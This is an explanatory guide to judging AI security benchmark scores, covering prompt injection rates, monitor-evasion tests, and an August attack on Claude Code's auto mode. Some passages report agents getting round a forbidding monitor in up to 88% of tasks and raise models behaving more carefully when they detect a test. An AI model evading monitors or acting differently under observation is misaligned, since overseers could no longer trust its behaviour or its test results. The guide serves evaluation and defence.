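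A guardrail may also have to stop an agent that nobody has attacked. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an action a monitor forbids. Given three tries, agents got around the monitor in up to 88% of tasks. The test involved no attacker, so an ASR wouldn't include these failures.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The evaluation in Anthropic's announcement used the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on July 17, 2026. When Anthropic published the results on August 7, it noted that OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review, which could change the results. Claude Code went from version 2.1.205 in the test to 2.1.257 by September 1. A newer model isn't always safer, either. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 16.20%, compared with 11.16% for Claude Opus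 4.5, though the gap could be due to chance.

The benchmark may also change. Hofer and colleagues expect to add new kinds of harm to Snyk's test, and they point out that this can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. A buyer who tracks a score over time needs to know which versions of the benchmark and the model produced each result.

### One step or the whole task

An agent works in steps. The model reads everything so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

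b3 tests a single step. Bazinska and colleagues reconstruct everything the model would have read at that moment, insert an attack, and score the model's next output. They built ten example applications, each with three levels of defence. To collect attacks, they ran a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications, and from 194,331 different attacks they selected 210 of the strongest. Each model then faced 21 attacks in each of the 30 situations, with five repetitions, or 3,150 calls in all.

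This design puts every model in the same situation, so the surrounding software can't explain the differences between them. Bazinska and colleagues also checked that the ranking held up when they selected or combined the attacks differently. But they acknowledge that testing a single step can't show how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model, or how an attack spreads through the rest of the system.

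Hofer and colleagues object that harm can come several steps after the one b3 scores, through a different tool, or as a side effect of an action with another purpose. Snyk therefore runs whole tasks in simulated workplaces and has a second model write adaptive attacks. Where possible, a program checks the outcome at the end, such as whether a secret reached an outside address.

The objection is sound, and an attack against Claude Code in August illustrates it. But single-step tests can also overstate risk by counting a harmful action that a later check would have stopped. The results of whole-task tests depend on how closely the simulated workplace resembles the buyer's, and on the skill of the attacking model. Snyk doesn't yet publish margins of error. Hofer and colleagues call any single score a lower bound on risk, because a stronger attacker might do better. They add that the ranking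 of the models still holds under the same attacker and tasks. A different attacker could reverse that ranking, as happened with GPT-4o and gpt-oss in the tests by He and colleagues.

b3 is useful for comparing models before a company has built the rest of its agent system. Once the system exists, a whole-task test in it is more informative, because the test then includes the company's own tools and permissions.

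### Zero successes, then three in five

Claude Code is a programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) approves or blocks each action, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers on August 14, 2026. To support the change, it published an evaluation it had commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

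Some of the publicity went beyond what the data showed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes an Anthropic employee who suggested the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's combined access to private data, untrusted material and a way to send information out, which makes attacks on the agent especially dangerous.

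On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). After an ordinary request to summarise a website, the attacker's code ran on the user's computer in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. According to Crosley, the main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack worked in three and four of five. Cornelißen (2026), in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, reports that another researcher also bypassed auto mode, using a very different method.

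Cornelißen points out that the 0% and the 80% are both correct. Chance can't explain the gap, so the two figures must measure different things. The Wilson interval for three successes in five runs is 23% to 88%, while the upper limit for the commissioned test is about 4%, even if each scenario's ten runs count as one.

The 0% success rate is for a list of attacks that Trajectory Labs had fixed in advance and kept from Anthropic. Trajectory Labs had refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. The result is good evidence that attacks of these kinds rarely work on the newer models. It doesn't show what someone can achieve by studying the product and building an attack for it.

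The 60% to 80% is how often one such attack works once an expert has built it. It isn't the share of all attacks that succeed, and it doesn't show how much effort the expert needed or how many other ideas failed. But an attacker who has found a working method has little reason to use any other, so for a company that expects targeted attacks, this figure is more worrying than the first, although it comes from only a few runs.

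The attack may not belong to the category Trajectory Labs measured. Willison accepted a reader's argument that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions hidden in the website. Instead, the model took a reasonable action that its surroundings made dangerous. A buyer who saw a prompt injection rate of 0% could still lose control of a computer in this way.

Rehberger also reports that in a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. A test that counts only successful attacks doesn't show whether a guardrail makes recovery harder.

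The commissioned test is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average ASR of the newest Claude models was only 0.09%. If the three models each faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the test mostly measured how well the models resisted these attacks on their own.

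The comparison with OpenAI is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes (5.83%) could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios. If they did, and each of those five was equally likely to favour either company, all five would have about a 6% chance of favouring the same one. The gap is more convincing if the successes were spread over more scenarios.

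Other results for auto mode show how much the figure depends on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 720 fixed prompt injection attempts per model (Trajectory Labs) | 0% succeeded |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions (Apollo Research) | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| Attacks built for Claude Code (Rehberger) | 60% to 80% succeeded in a few runs |

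The first three results all come from Anthropic's own announcement, so anyone who read the whole page would have known that the classifier misses things. Anthropic also says there that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". Its position was that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00%. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a classifier, but it means a buyer shouldn't use the 0.00% to decide whether isolation is necessary. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. It is unclear whether those changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

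### From a successful attack to actual harm

A buyer wants to avoid harm, which an ASR measures only indirectly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled reason for their levels. They also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

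They suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Their example combines refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the results in their table don't follow from the formula and may have been swapped, so the last column here is a new calculation:

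| Subject | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refused violent requests least often, but sexual requests were so much more common that it would answer about six times as many of them. A buyer with logs from a similar chatbot could make the same calculation for its own users.

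The method assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the test. It also leaves out severity, even though one answer about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of answers with sexual content. It is least useful for prompt injection, because logs of ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how often attackers will plant hostile material once a system is worth attacking.

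Anthropic's announcement includes data that measure harm in use more directly. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

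This supports the view that auto mode prevents some real damage, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an average session. Most of this harm presumably came from the agent's own mistakes, which a prompt injection score doesn't measure.

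A direct test of whether scores predict incidents would require incident records for many models, along with data on how much people used each model and for what. A popular model can have more incidents than a less secure one simply because more people use it, so incident counts alone can't confirm or refute a ranking.

### Better at the test

Scores become less informative when developers train their models on the test. This can happen by accident, because models learn from huge amounts of text that may include published benchmarks. Developers can also fit a model to a public benchmark by testing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that improve its score.

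Some testers, such as Gray Swan, therefore keep their test items private. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their best attacks from the public version of b3, partly to prevent misuse. The withheld attacks are much stronger, with an average score of 0.56 out of 1 across models, compared with 0.18 for the published ones. So a buyer who runs the public set will get lower scores, which make a model look safer and can't be compared with the official ranking.

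Testers can also check whether an improvement extends to attacks the developer hasn't seen. Apollo Research, a British company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set that it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks from the same testers, but it might not help against an attacker with a different approach.

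Most benchmarks look for problems that researchers already know. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 benchmarks tested predefined risks with predetermined triggers, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Fixing every problem a benchmark tests for is useful, but it improves the score faster than it improves security in general.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in use. Clues could include invented company names, or a task with no apparent purpose except to contain an attack. Snyk tries to make its attacks look like ordinary messages and tool results, which should help but doesn't prove that the agent can't detect the test. A tester could run the same attacks in two settings that differ only in how artificial they look. If the ASR is higher in the more realistic setting, the usual test probably underestimates the danger.

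### Safety or general ability

A model may also score better simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability and with the amount of training compute. It calls presenting such gains in ability as progress in safety "safetywashing". According to Conley and Chang's summary, the correlation was strong for truthfulness and for resistance to fixed attacks, but relatively weak for resistance to adaptive attacks.

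Later results for security are mixed, so general ability is a poor substitute for a security test. Bazinska and colleagues found that larger models weren't meaningfully more secure than smaller ones from the same family, at least without reasoning. More expensive models generally did better, and newer ones only slightly better. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn test, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 24.68%, about twice that of its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%).

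A score that correlates with ability can still be accurate, because a more capable model may really be better at spotting a disguised request. But it may also do more damage when an attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early model that can't help design a weapon however badly it behaves. GPT-5 is far more capable and could be more dangerous. A buyer who replaces a model with a more capable one should check what the new model could do with the same tools, even if its attack success rate is lower.

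A good score on one kind of safety test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning came 13th overall in b3 but first on attacks that seek harmful content. A company that chose it for a public chatbot on that basis might be disappointed if it later used the model to read hostile e-mails.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 remedies. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, assesses whether a benchmark is comprehensive, understandable, consistent, correct and likely to remain useful over time.

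Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and its risk is the product of the two. A benchmark earns points by reducing that risk. One possible failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers may be able to run a test as often as they like, which makes it easier to train for. Restricting access lowers the likelihood of this failure by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, earned these points, while WinoGrande, a public test of reasoning, did not.

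All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of the five areas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* entry lists the benchmarks by code instead of name. Their average reliability there ranges from 0.115 to 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only two are above 0.5.

BenchRisk's scores depend heavily on judgement, because experts estimated both the severities and the effect of each remedy. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. The researchers also worked from public documents, so a well-run benchmark with poor documentation could get a low score. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, and it doesn't test whether a benchmark's results hold up in use.

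Wider reviews also found that benchmarks often leave out important information. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed explicitly described their blind spots, and most gave no confidence intervals. The review that Arawjo cites found the same problem in tests of language models in general.

### Publishers with something to sell

Many publishers of security scores, including Cisco, F5, Gray Swan, Snyk and Lakera (where most of b3's researchers work), sell security products or services, so high attack success rates are good for their business. A developer that commissions a test of its own product benefits from low rates. Researchers who break well-known products gain attention, which can lead to paid work.

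These interests don't make a result false. Snyk was criticising a competitor's work when it criticised b3, but Bazinska and colleagues had already acknowledged much of what it said. Conley and Chang state that their prompts are deliberately difficult, even though a company selling defences has little commercial reason to say so. Anthropic disclosed that the test it commissioned left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser tools, and that a newer version of its competitor's guardrail was already available.

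A publisher's interests can still influence which tests it runs, which results it publishes and which number it puts in the headline. Suppose a developer commissions five separate tests of 100 attacks each on a model with a true ASR of 5%. If it publishes only the best result, the published ASR will typically be about 2.5%, even though every tester worked honestly. A seller of defences could make the same model look more vulnerable than it is by publishing only the worst result.

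Buyers can't detect commercial bias from a single published score. They can ask who chose the attacks and settings, whether the developer saw the attacks in advance, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result. They can also check whether publishers with opposite interests agree. If a guardrail vendor's test and a developer-funded test both show that a model is weak against the same kind of attack, commercial bias probably doesn't explain the result.

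## How should a buyer use scores to choose a model?

A buyer who begins with a leaderboard can easily end up adopting its publisher's priorities. It is better to begin with the planned use and decide what a score would have to show before looking at any. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down who is likely to attack the system, how, and the worst thing a successful attack could do.
2. Keep only the attack categories that match.
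3. Set a limit for each of those categories.
4. Check which model version and settings each score covers, how many attempts the attacker had, who or what judged the results, and how large the uncertainty is.
5. Compare the candidates on the same test.
6. Test the full system, with its tools and guardrails.
7. Repeat the test after every change.

### An assistant that reads outside email

Suppose a company wants an assistant that summarises incoming email and drafts replies. The assistant can also search the mailbox and send messages. Anyone who knows an employee's address can attack it by hiding instructions in an email. The worst likely outcome is that the assistant sends confidential messages to a stranger. Only employees can prompt it directly, and few will ask it for help with a crime.

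Prompt injection is the category that matches this use, especially attacks meant to steal data or trigger unwanted actions. Harmful content matters less, though a hidden instruction might still make the assistant draft an abusive reply in the company's name. Attacks through images matter only if the assistant opens pictures, and multi-turn attacks only if it answers outsiders on its own.

A company should set its limits before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to choose limits that its favourite model meets. If it expects 1,000 hostile emails a year and could cope with 30 minor incidents, such as misleading summaries, its limit for prompt injection is a 3% attack success rate. It might accept a limit of 30% for harmful content.

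Leaks of confidential messages need a much stricter limit. If the company would accept only one leak in ten years, no more than one hostile email in 10,000 can succeed. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 30,000 attacks without a success to show that a model meets this limit. The company is unlikely to find a test of that size, so it will have to prevent leaks in some other way.

Two new invented models, A and B, are on the shortlist:

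| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), prompt injection | 1% | 6% |
| ASR, harmful content | 20% | 3% |
| Average with equal weights | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Successes in 500 injection tests | 5 | 30 |
| 95% Wilson interval for injection | 0.4% to 2.3% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| Expected successes in 1,000 hostile emails | 10 | 60 |

A is the better choice for this use because it meets both limits, while even the low end of B's interval for prompt injection is above 3%. The equal average makes B look more than twice as safe, and A has the better average only if prompt injection gets more than 77% of the weight.

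The gap between the models on injection is 5 percentage points. With 500 tests each, its 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 7.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 tests each, the interval would run from about 0 to 10, and the company couldn't be confident that A was better.

The company still has to check that the two rates were measured the same way. Suppose the tester gave attackers one try at each attack on A but ten tries on B. If all attacks were equally likely to work and the tries were independent, B's 6% would correspond to about 0.6% per try, and B would be the safer model. The result could also reverse if the tester used an outdated model version or a setting the company won't use, or if the judge counted an instruction the model only quoted as one it obeyed. If the candidates' scores come from different tests, the company can still reject a model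 whose score is far above the company's limit. To rank the others, it has to find, commission or run a common test.

Even with A, the company should expect about ten successful attacks a year, or anywhere from 4 to 23 given the uncertainty of the test. The number will be higher if real attackers are more skilled than the tester. The company therefore has to limit what the assistant's tools can do, for example by requiring the user's approval for every message to a new outside address. If users stopped nine out of ten wrongful messages, and every successful attack tried to send one, about one a year would get through with A and six with B. But people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

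A rule outside the model that blocks all automatic messages to outsiders would stop this kind of leak with either model, without anyone having to watch for it. The choice between A and B would then mainly affect less serious incidents. To check that the rule works, the company can send hostile emails to a test mailbox and have a program record whether any message leaves it.

The company should repeat this test whenever the model, its settings, its instructions, its tools or a guardrail changes. The test must be large enough to detect the change the company fears. If A's ASR rose from 1% to 3%, comparing 500 attacks before the change with 500 after it would detect the increase only about six times in ten. Using 1,000 attacks each time would detect it about nine times in ten.

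### Comparing models when no benchmark fits

Many buyers won't find a published test that matches their use. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that wants to run a language model on its own computers to guide people through public services. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, contains no safety tests, and a small agency may not be able to afford a labelled benchmark. The researchers built SimpleAudit, an open-source tool that such an agency can use to write its own scenarios and compare models on them.

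Each scenario describes a risky situation. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and puts the target under pressure over several turns. A judge then grades the conversation from 0, for the most severe failure, to 4, for the safest result:

score = 100 × average grade ÷ 4

critical rate = share of conversations graded 0

A higher score is safer, and a lower critical rate is safer.

Without human labels, nobody can check whether the judge's grades are right, so Gautam and colleagues asked instead whether the test behaves as a measuring instrument should. They ran three checks, all on the same eight Norwegian scenarios.

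A buyer can first check whether the score responds to a known difference. The researchers compared three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse, running each model and copy ten times. With the strongest local judge and auditor, a randomly chosen run of the normal model had a 98% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a run of its altered copy. The chance was at least 89% with every pair of judge and auditor that the researchers considered reliable. A test that failed this check would be useless, but passing it is fairly easy. A test that passes may still not be able to distinguish the models on a buyer's shortlist, which will usually differ much less.

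The second check is whether scores depend mainly on the target model. The researchers varied the target, the auditor and the judge, then calculated how much of the variation in scores each accounted for after removing the effects of the other two. The target accounted for 52%, the auditor for 28% and the judge for 25%. (Shares calculated this way needn't add up to 100%.) Among the normal models alone, which are closer to a real shortlist, the shares were 86%, 73% and 69%, and the target's confidence interval slightly overlapped with the auditor's. Changing the auditor can therefore affect a score almost as much as changing the model.

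The third check is whether scores are stable from run to run. For the normal models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. That spread suggests that a fresh ten-run average for one scenario would typically be nearly 3 points from its long-run value. A total over many scenarios should be steadier. The researchers conclude that ten runs make scores stable within about one point, because an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from the ten-run average. This is too optimistic, since those nine runs make up most of the ten-run average.

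The checks can also expose a bad measure. The researchers applied them to Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which rates conversations on 38 dimensions. Its rating for "concerning" behaviour passed all three checks. Its rating for unprompted bizarre behaviour was stable and depended mostly on the target, but for two of the three model sizes it didn't distinguish the normal model from the altered copy. A buyer who had checked only stability and the target's influence would have accepted a score that had little to do with safety.

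### Weak judges and strong auditors

A buyer who runs everything locally may want to save money by using a small judge. Gautam and colleagues compared local judges with GPT-5 on the same conversations. They counted a miss when GPT-5 rated a failure high or critical and the local judge rated it low or passed the model. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44% of these failures. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when its verdicts were compared with its own earlier ones. GPT-5 can be wrong too, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. But a 44% miss rate is a good reason not to use the smallest judge, even if it ranks the models in the right order.

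A strong auditor can cause the opposite problem. When GPT-5 was the auditor, all the normal models got such low and similar scores that it was almost impossible to tell them apart. The researchers therefore recommend an auditor whose ability matches that of the models under test.

That is sensible for a ranking, but a buyer who expects skilled attackers shouldn't dismiss the low scores. If a strong auditor breaks every candidate, choosing between them offers little protection, and the buyer needs guardrails or a less risky use for the model. A vendor could also make its model look good by choosing a weak auditor. The buyer should ask which auditor the vendor used and, if possible, have someone repeat the test with a stronger one.

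### Borealis and Gemma in Norwegian

Gautam and colleagues then used SimpleAudit to compare two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model went through 36 Norwegian scenarios ten times, with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as both auditor and judge. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6. The table shows Borealis's result minus Gemma's, in percentage points:

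| Category, largest models | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Norwegian language | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| All scenarios | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis is safer overall by both measures. In the language category, however, it has a slightly better average but more critical failures, so the choice depends on which measure matters more to the agency. Results also vary by category at other model sizes. At 12 billion parameters, for example, Borealis leads by 10.2 points on public-sector scenarios but trails by 0.9 on language.

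The overall lead is fairly solid for these scenarios. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, counting only the variation between reruns. The exception in the language category is much weaker, because the published percentages imply only eight language scenarios, or 80 conversations per model, so the 3.8-point difference is three conversations. An agency that cares most about language should write more language scenarios before choosing a model.

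Winning the comparison also doesn't make Borealis acceptable. Its largest version had a critical failure in 15.3% of conversations and passed only 21.7% outright. The researchers describe the results as material for expert review, not clearance to use a model. They say that, with a fixed setup, SimpleAudit scores can show that one model does better than another, in which categories they differ, and whether the critical rate crosses a threshold. The scores can't show that a model is safe in general or complies with the law, or that the scenarios cover every important failure.

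Another experiment gives buyers a reason to include language when they describe the planned use. On Norwegian scenarios, the largest Gemma model averaged 44 and a Qwen3.5 model of the same size averaged 60, a lead of 16 points for Qwen. On English scenarios, Gemma averaged 22 and Qwen 84, a lead of 62 points. The two sets of scenarios covered different subjects, and the judge was another Qwen model, so language may not explain the whole difference. But a Norwegian agency that relied on the English result could greatly overestimate how much it would gain by choosing Qwen.

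### Cisco's three checks

In their study for Cisco, Conley and Chang recommend three routine checks for organisations that deploy models. One is to publish the attack success rate for each multi-turn attack strategy with every model release. This check would suit almost any test because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it requires enough attacks in each group. Conley and Chang left a sixth strategy out of their results because it had too few attacks.

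Another check is to hold a release for review if the ASR rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most successful attack procedures or the three most successful content types. In a group of 200 prompts, a rise of that size can easily happen by chance, and checking six groups makes a false alarm more likely. If every prompt works a quarter of the time, a given group's ASR will rise by more than 3 points about 23% of the time even though the model hasn't changed. If the groups were independent, at least one of the six would rise that much in nearly 80% of releases. False alarms would be less common if most prompts either always worked or never did.

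A 3-point threshold is too lenient for rare but serious failures. The email assistant's ASR for prompt injection could rise from 1% to 4%, or from 10 to 40 successes a year, without triggering a review. A buyer who uses another test should first run it several times on an unchanged model to see how much the ASR for each group of attacks varies. The threshold should be larger than that variation but small enough to catch a rise that would do real damage. If no threshold meets both conditions, the test needs more attacks in that group.

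Finally, Conley and Chang want a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points. This rule flags 8 of their 15 models, but they don't explain why they chose 15. It measures inconsistency rather than danger, so a model with an ASR of 60% in both tests would not be flagged. The rule does flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR in the study. That model probably deserves a review, but because of its single-turn ASR of 34% rather than the gap between its scores. A 20% limit on multi-turn ASR would flag the other seven models.

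The 15-point figure also depends on how Cisco counts successes. Its multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks that succeed. If Cisco instead counted conversations with at least one success, Claude Opus 4.5's rate could rise from 11% to as much as 54%, which would put its gap far above 15 points. A buyer using a different test can treat a large gap as a reason to read some transcripts, but should set separate limits for single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

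### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance deals mostly with how to run and report tests. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing a benchmark to fit a stated objective, running it, and reporting the results. NIST says that good practice can inform procurement, and that benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money but can't meet every evaluation objective.

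Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews these practices and proposes additions. The researchers, who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, recommend running every task several times and reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. They also want publishers to say whether a result is good enough for unattended use. A system that is right 90% of the time may be suitable if a person checks its work but inadequate if nobody does. The email assistant, for example, might be reliable enough to draft replies for a person to review but not to send them on its own. The Princeton tests measured how reliably agents did ordinary work, so they don't provide attack success rates.

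The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK AI Security Institute, published guidance for testers in July 2026. It advises them to define exactly what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and match the conditions of real use as far as they can. It also tells them to compare an automated judge with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't cover attack testing, but this advice applies equally well to security scores. The network adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity and external validity (the results also hold in real conditions). A buyer can ask a developer for evidence that its evaluations meet these requirements.

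In August, NIST published a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around the objectives of the organisation using the AI. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes the framework's lack of a standard list of tests. Marks argues that a passing score can create false confidence if managers don't ask exactly what the system passed.

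*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), applies to most federal purchases of AI that began after September 2025, but not to national security systems. It tells agencies to list potential risks and foreseeable uses early on and then, where practicable, to seek tests that closely reflect the real operating environment, including the agency's own networks. It also encourages them to write performance requirements so that they can assess a vendor's claims before awarding a contract and monitor the system afterwards. A leaderboard score can help an agency decide which products to test, but it can't replace a test on the agency's network.

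The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, has proposed a stricter contract clause. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the first draft let the government test a contractor's system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods. If the system failed the government's "Unbiased AI Principles", the government could stop using it or end the contract. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June version keeps the unannounced tests but would require the government to reveal its benchmarks if it cited biased AI to justify action against a contractor. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Association for Competitive Technology's *Public Comments on Proposed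 GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) appeared.

Secret tests are harder to train for, but the vendor can't point out a faulty judge or an unrealistic setup beforehand. Disclosing the tests after a failure is a reasonable compromise. However, the principles a contractor can lose its contract for violating are about bias, and a system could satisfy them and still follow instructions hidden in an email.

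Conley and Chang note that neither NIST's general risk framework nor the security provisions of the EU's AI Act specifies whether tests should be single-turn or multi-turn. They suggest that buyers either require vendors to disclose the rates for both or commission an independent multi-turn test before approving a model. This makes sense for a public chatbot. For the email assistant, a prompt injection rate would be more useful than either.

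### Why a poor score can be decisive

A poor score on a relevant test can be enough to reject a model, because even one successful attack proves that the model can fail in a particular way. But a model that resisted a thousand attacks in testing may still fail when an attacker tries something the tester didn't, so a good score isn't enough to approve it.

Mistakes also differ in their consequences. If several models can do the job, wrongly rejecting one may mean slightly worse performance or a higher price, while wrongly approving one may lead to a data leak. If only one model can do the job, wrongly rejecting it matters more, so the buyer should investigate a poor score more carefully before giving up on the model.

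A buyer should check a poor score before relying on it, even when there are many alternatives. Grok 4.3's score in F5's index rose by 54 points in a month, so anyone who rejected the model in July may have acted on a temporary result. Rejecting a model is justified if the failures are in a category that matters for the use, if people have confirmed a sample of them, and if the ASR exceeds the limit by more than its margin of error. The buyer should also consider whether a guardrail could solve the problem. Model B fails the company's 3% limit for prompt injection, but it might be acceptable in an assistant that can't send messages or search the mailbox.

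If every candidate fails, it is usually better to change the use than to raise the limit until one passes. The buyer could, for example, take away a tool or have a person check the results. The buyer set the limit according to how much damage they could tolerate, and that amount doesn't change because the available models are weak.

Before approving the assistant, the email company needs evidence that its block on outgoing messages works, that someone will notice a successful attack, and that it can switch the assistant off. A model score doesn't provide that evidence, but Model A's 1% helps the company estimate how often it will need those protections.

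### Buyers too small to test

A small charity or medical practice may have nobody who can run a benchmark. Marks suggests four questions that people without technical training can ask about any evaluation: what the tester wanted to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A buyer of an AI product can make them more specific:

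- Did the test cover the same model version, settings, tools and guardrails that we will get?
- How many attacks were there in each category, and how many succeeded?
- How many attempts did the attacker have at each goal?
- Who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded, and did people check a sample?
- What is the worst thing a successful attack could do with the permissions we will give the product?

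The raw counts are especially useful because they let the buyer apply the 3/n rule to a claim that no attack succeeded. The last question is useful even if the vendor has no test results, because the answer depends on the product's permissions. If the vendor can't say which version the tester used, the buyer shouldn't assume the score applies to the product.

Independent results can help, but a small buyer has to check what they cover. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme's first tests are for models that process images as well as text, so they are of little use to someone choosing an email assistant.

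A small buyer can also ask for contract terms that don't require technical knowledge. The vendor could agree to announce model changes in advance, repeat its security test after each one, and report successful attacks promptly. The buyer could also ask for the right to leave without penalty if the test results get worse. Large vendors may refuse to negotiate, but some may already offer such terms to bigger customers.

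Even a small test can reveal a serious weakness. Suppose the vendor demonstrates its product on 20 emails with harmless hidden instructions. If the true ASR is 20%, there is about a 99% chance that the assistant will follow the instructions in at least one email. If it follows none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the buyer should give the assistant only permissions that would do little damage if an attacker used them. The buyer could start with an assistant that can draft emails but not send them, in a separate mailbox with nothing confidential.
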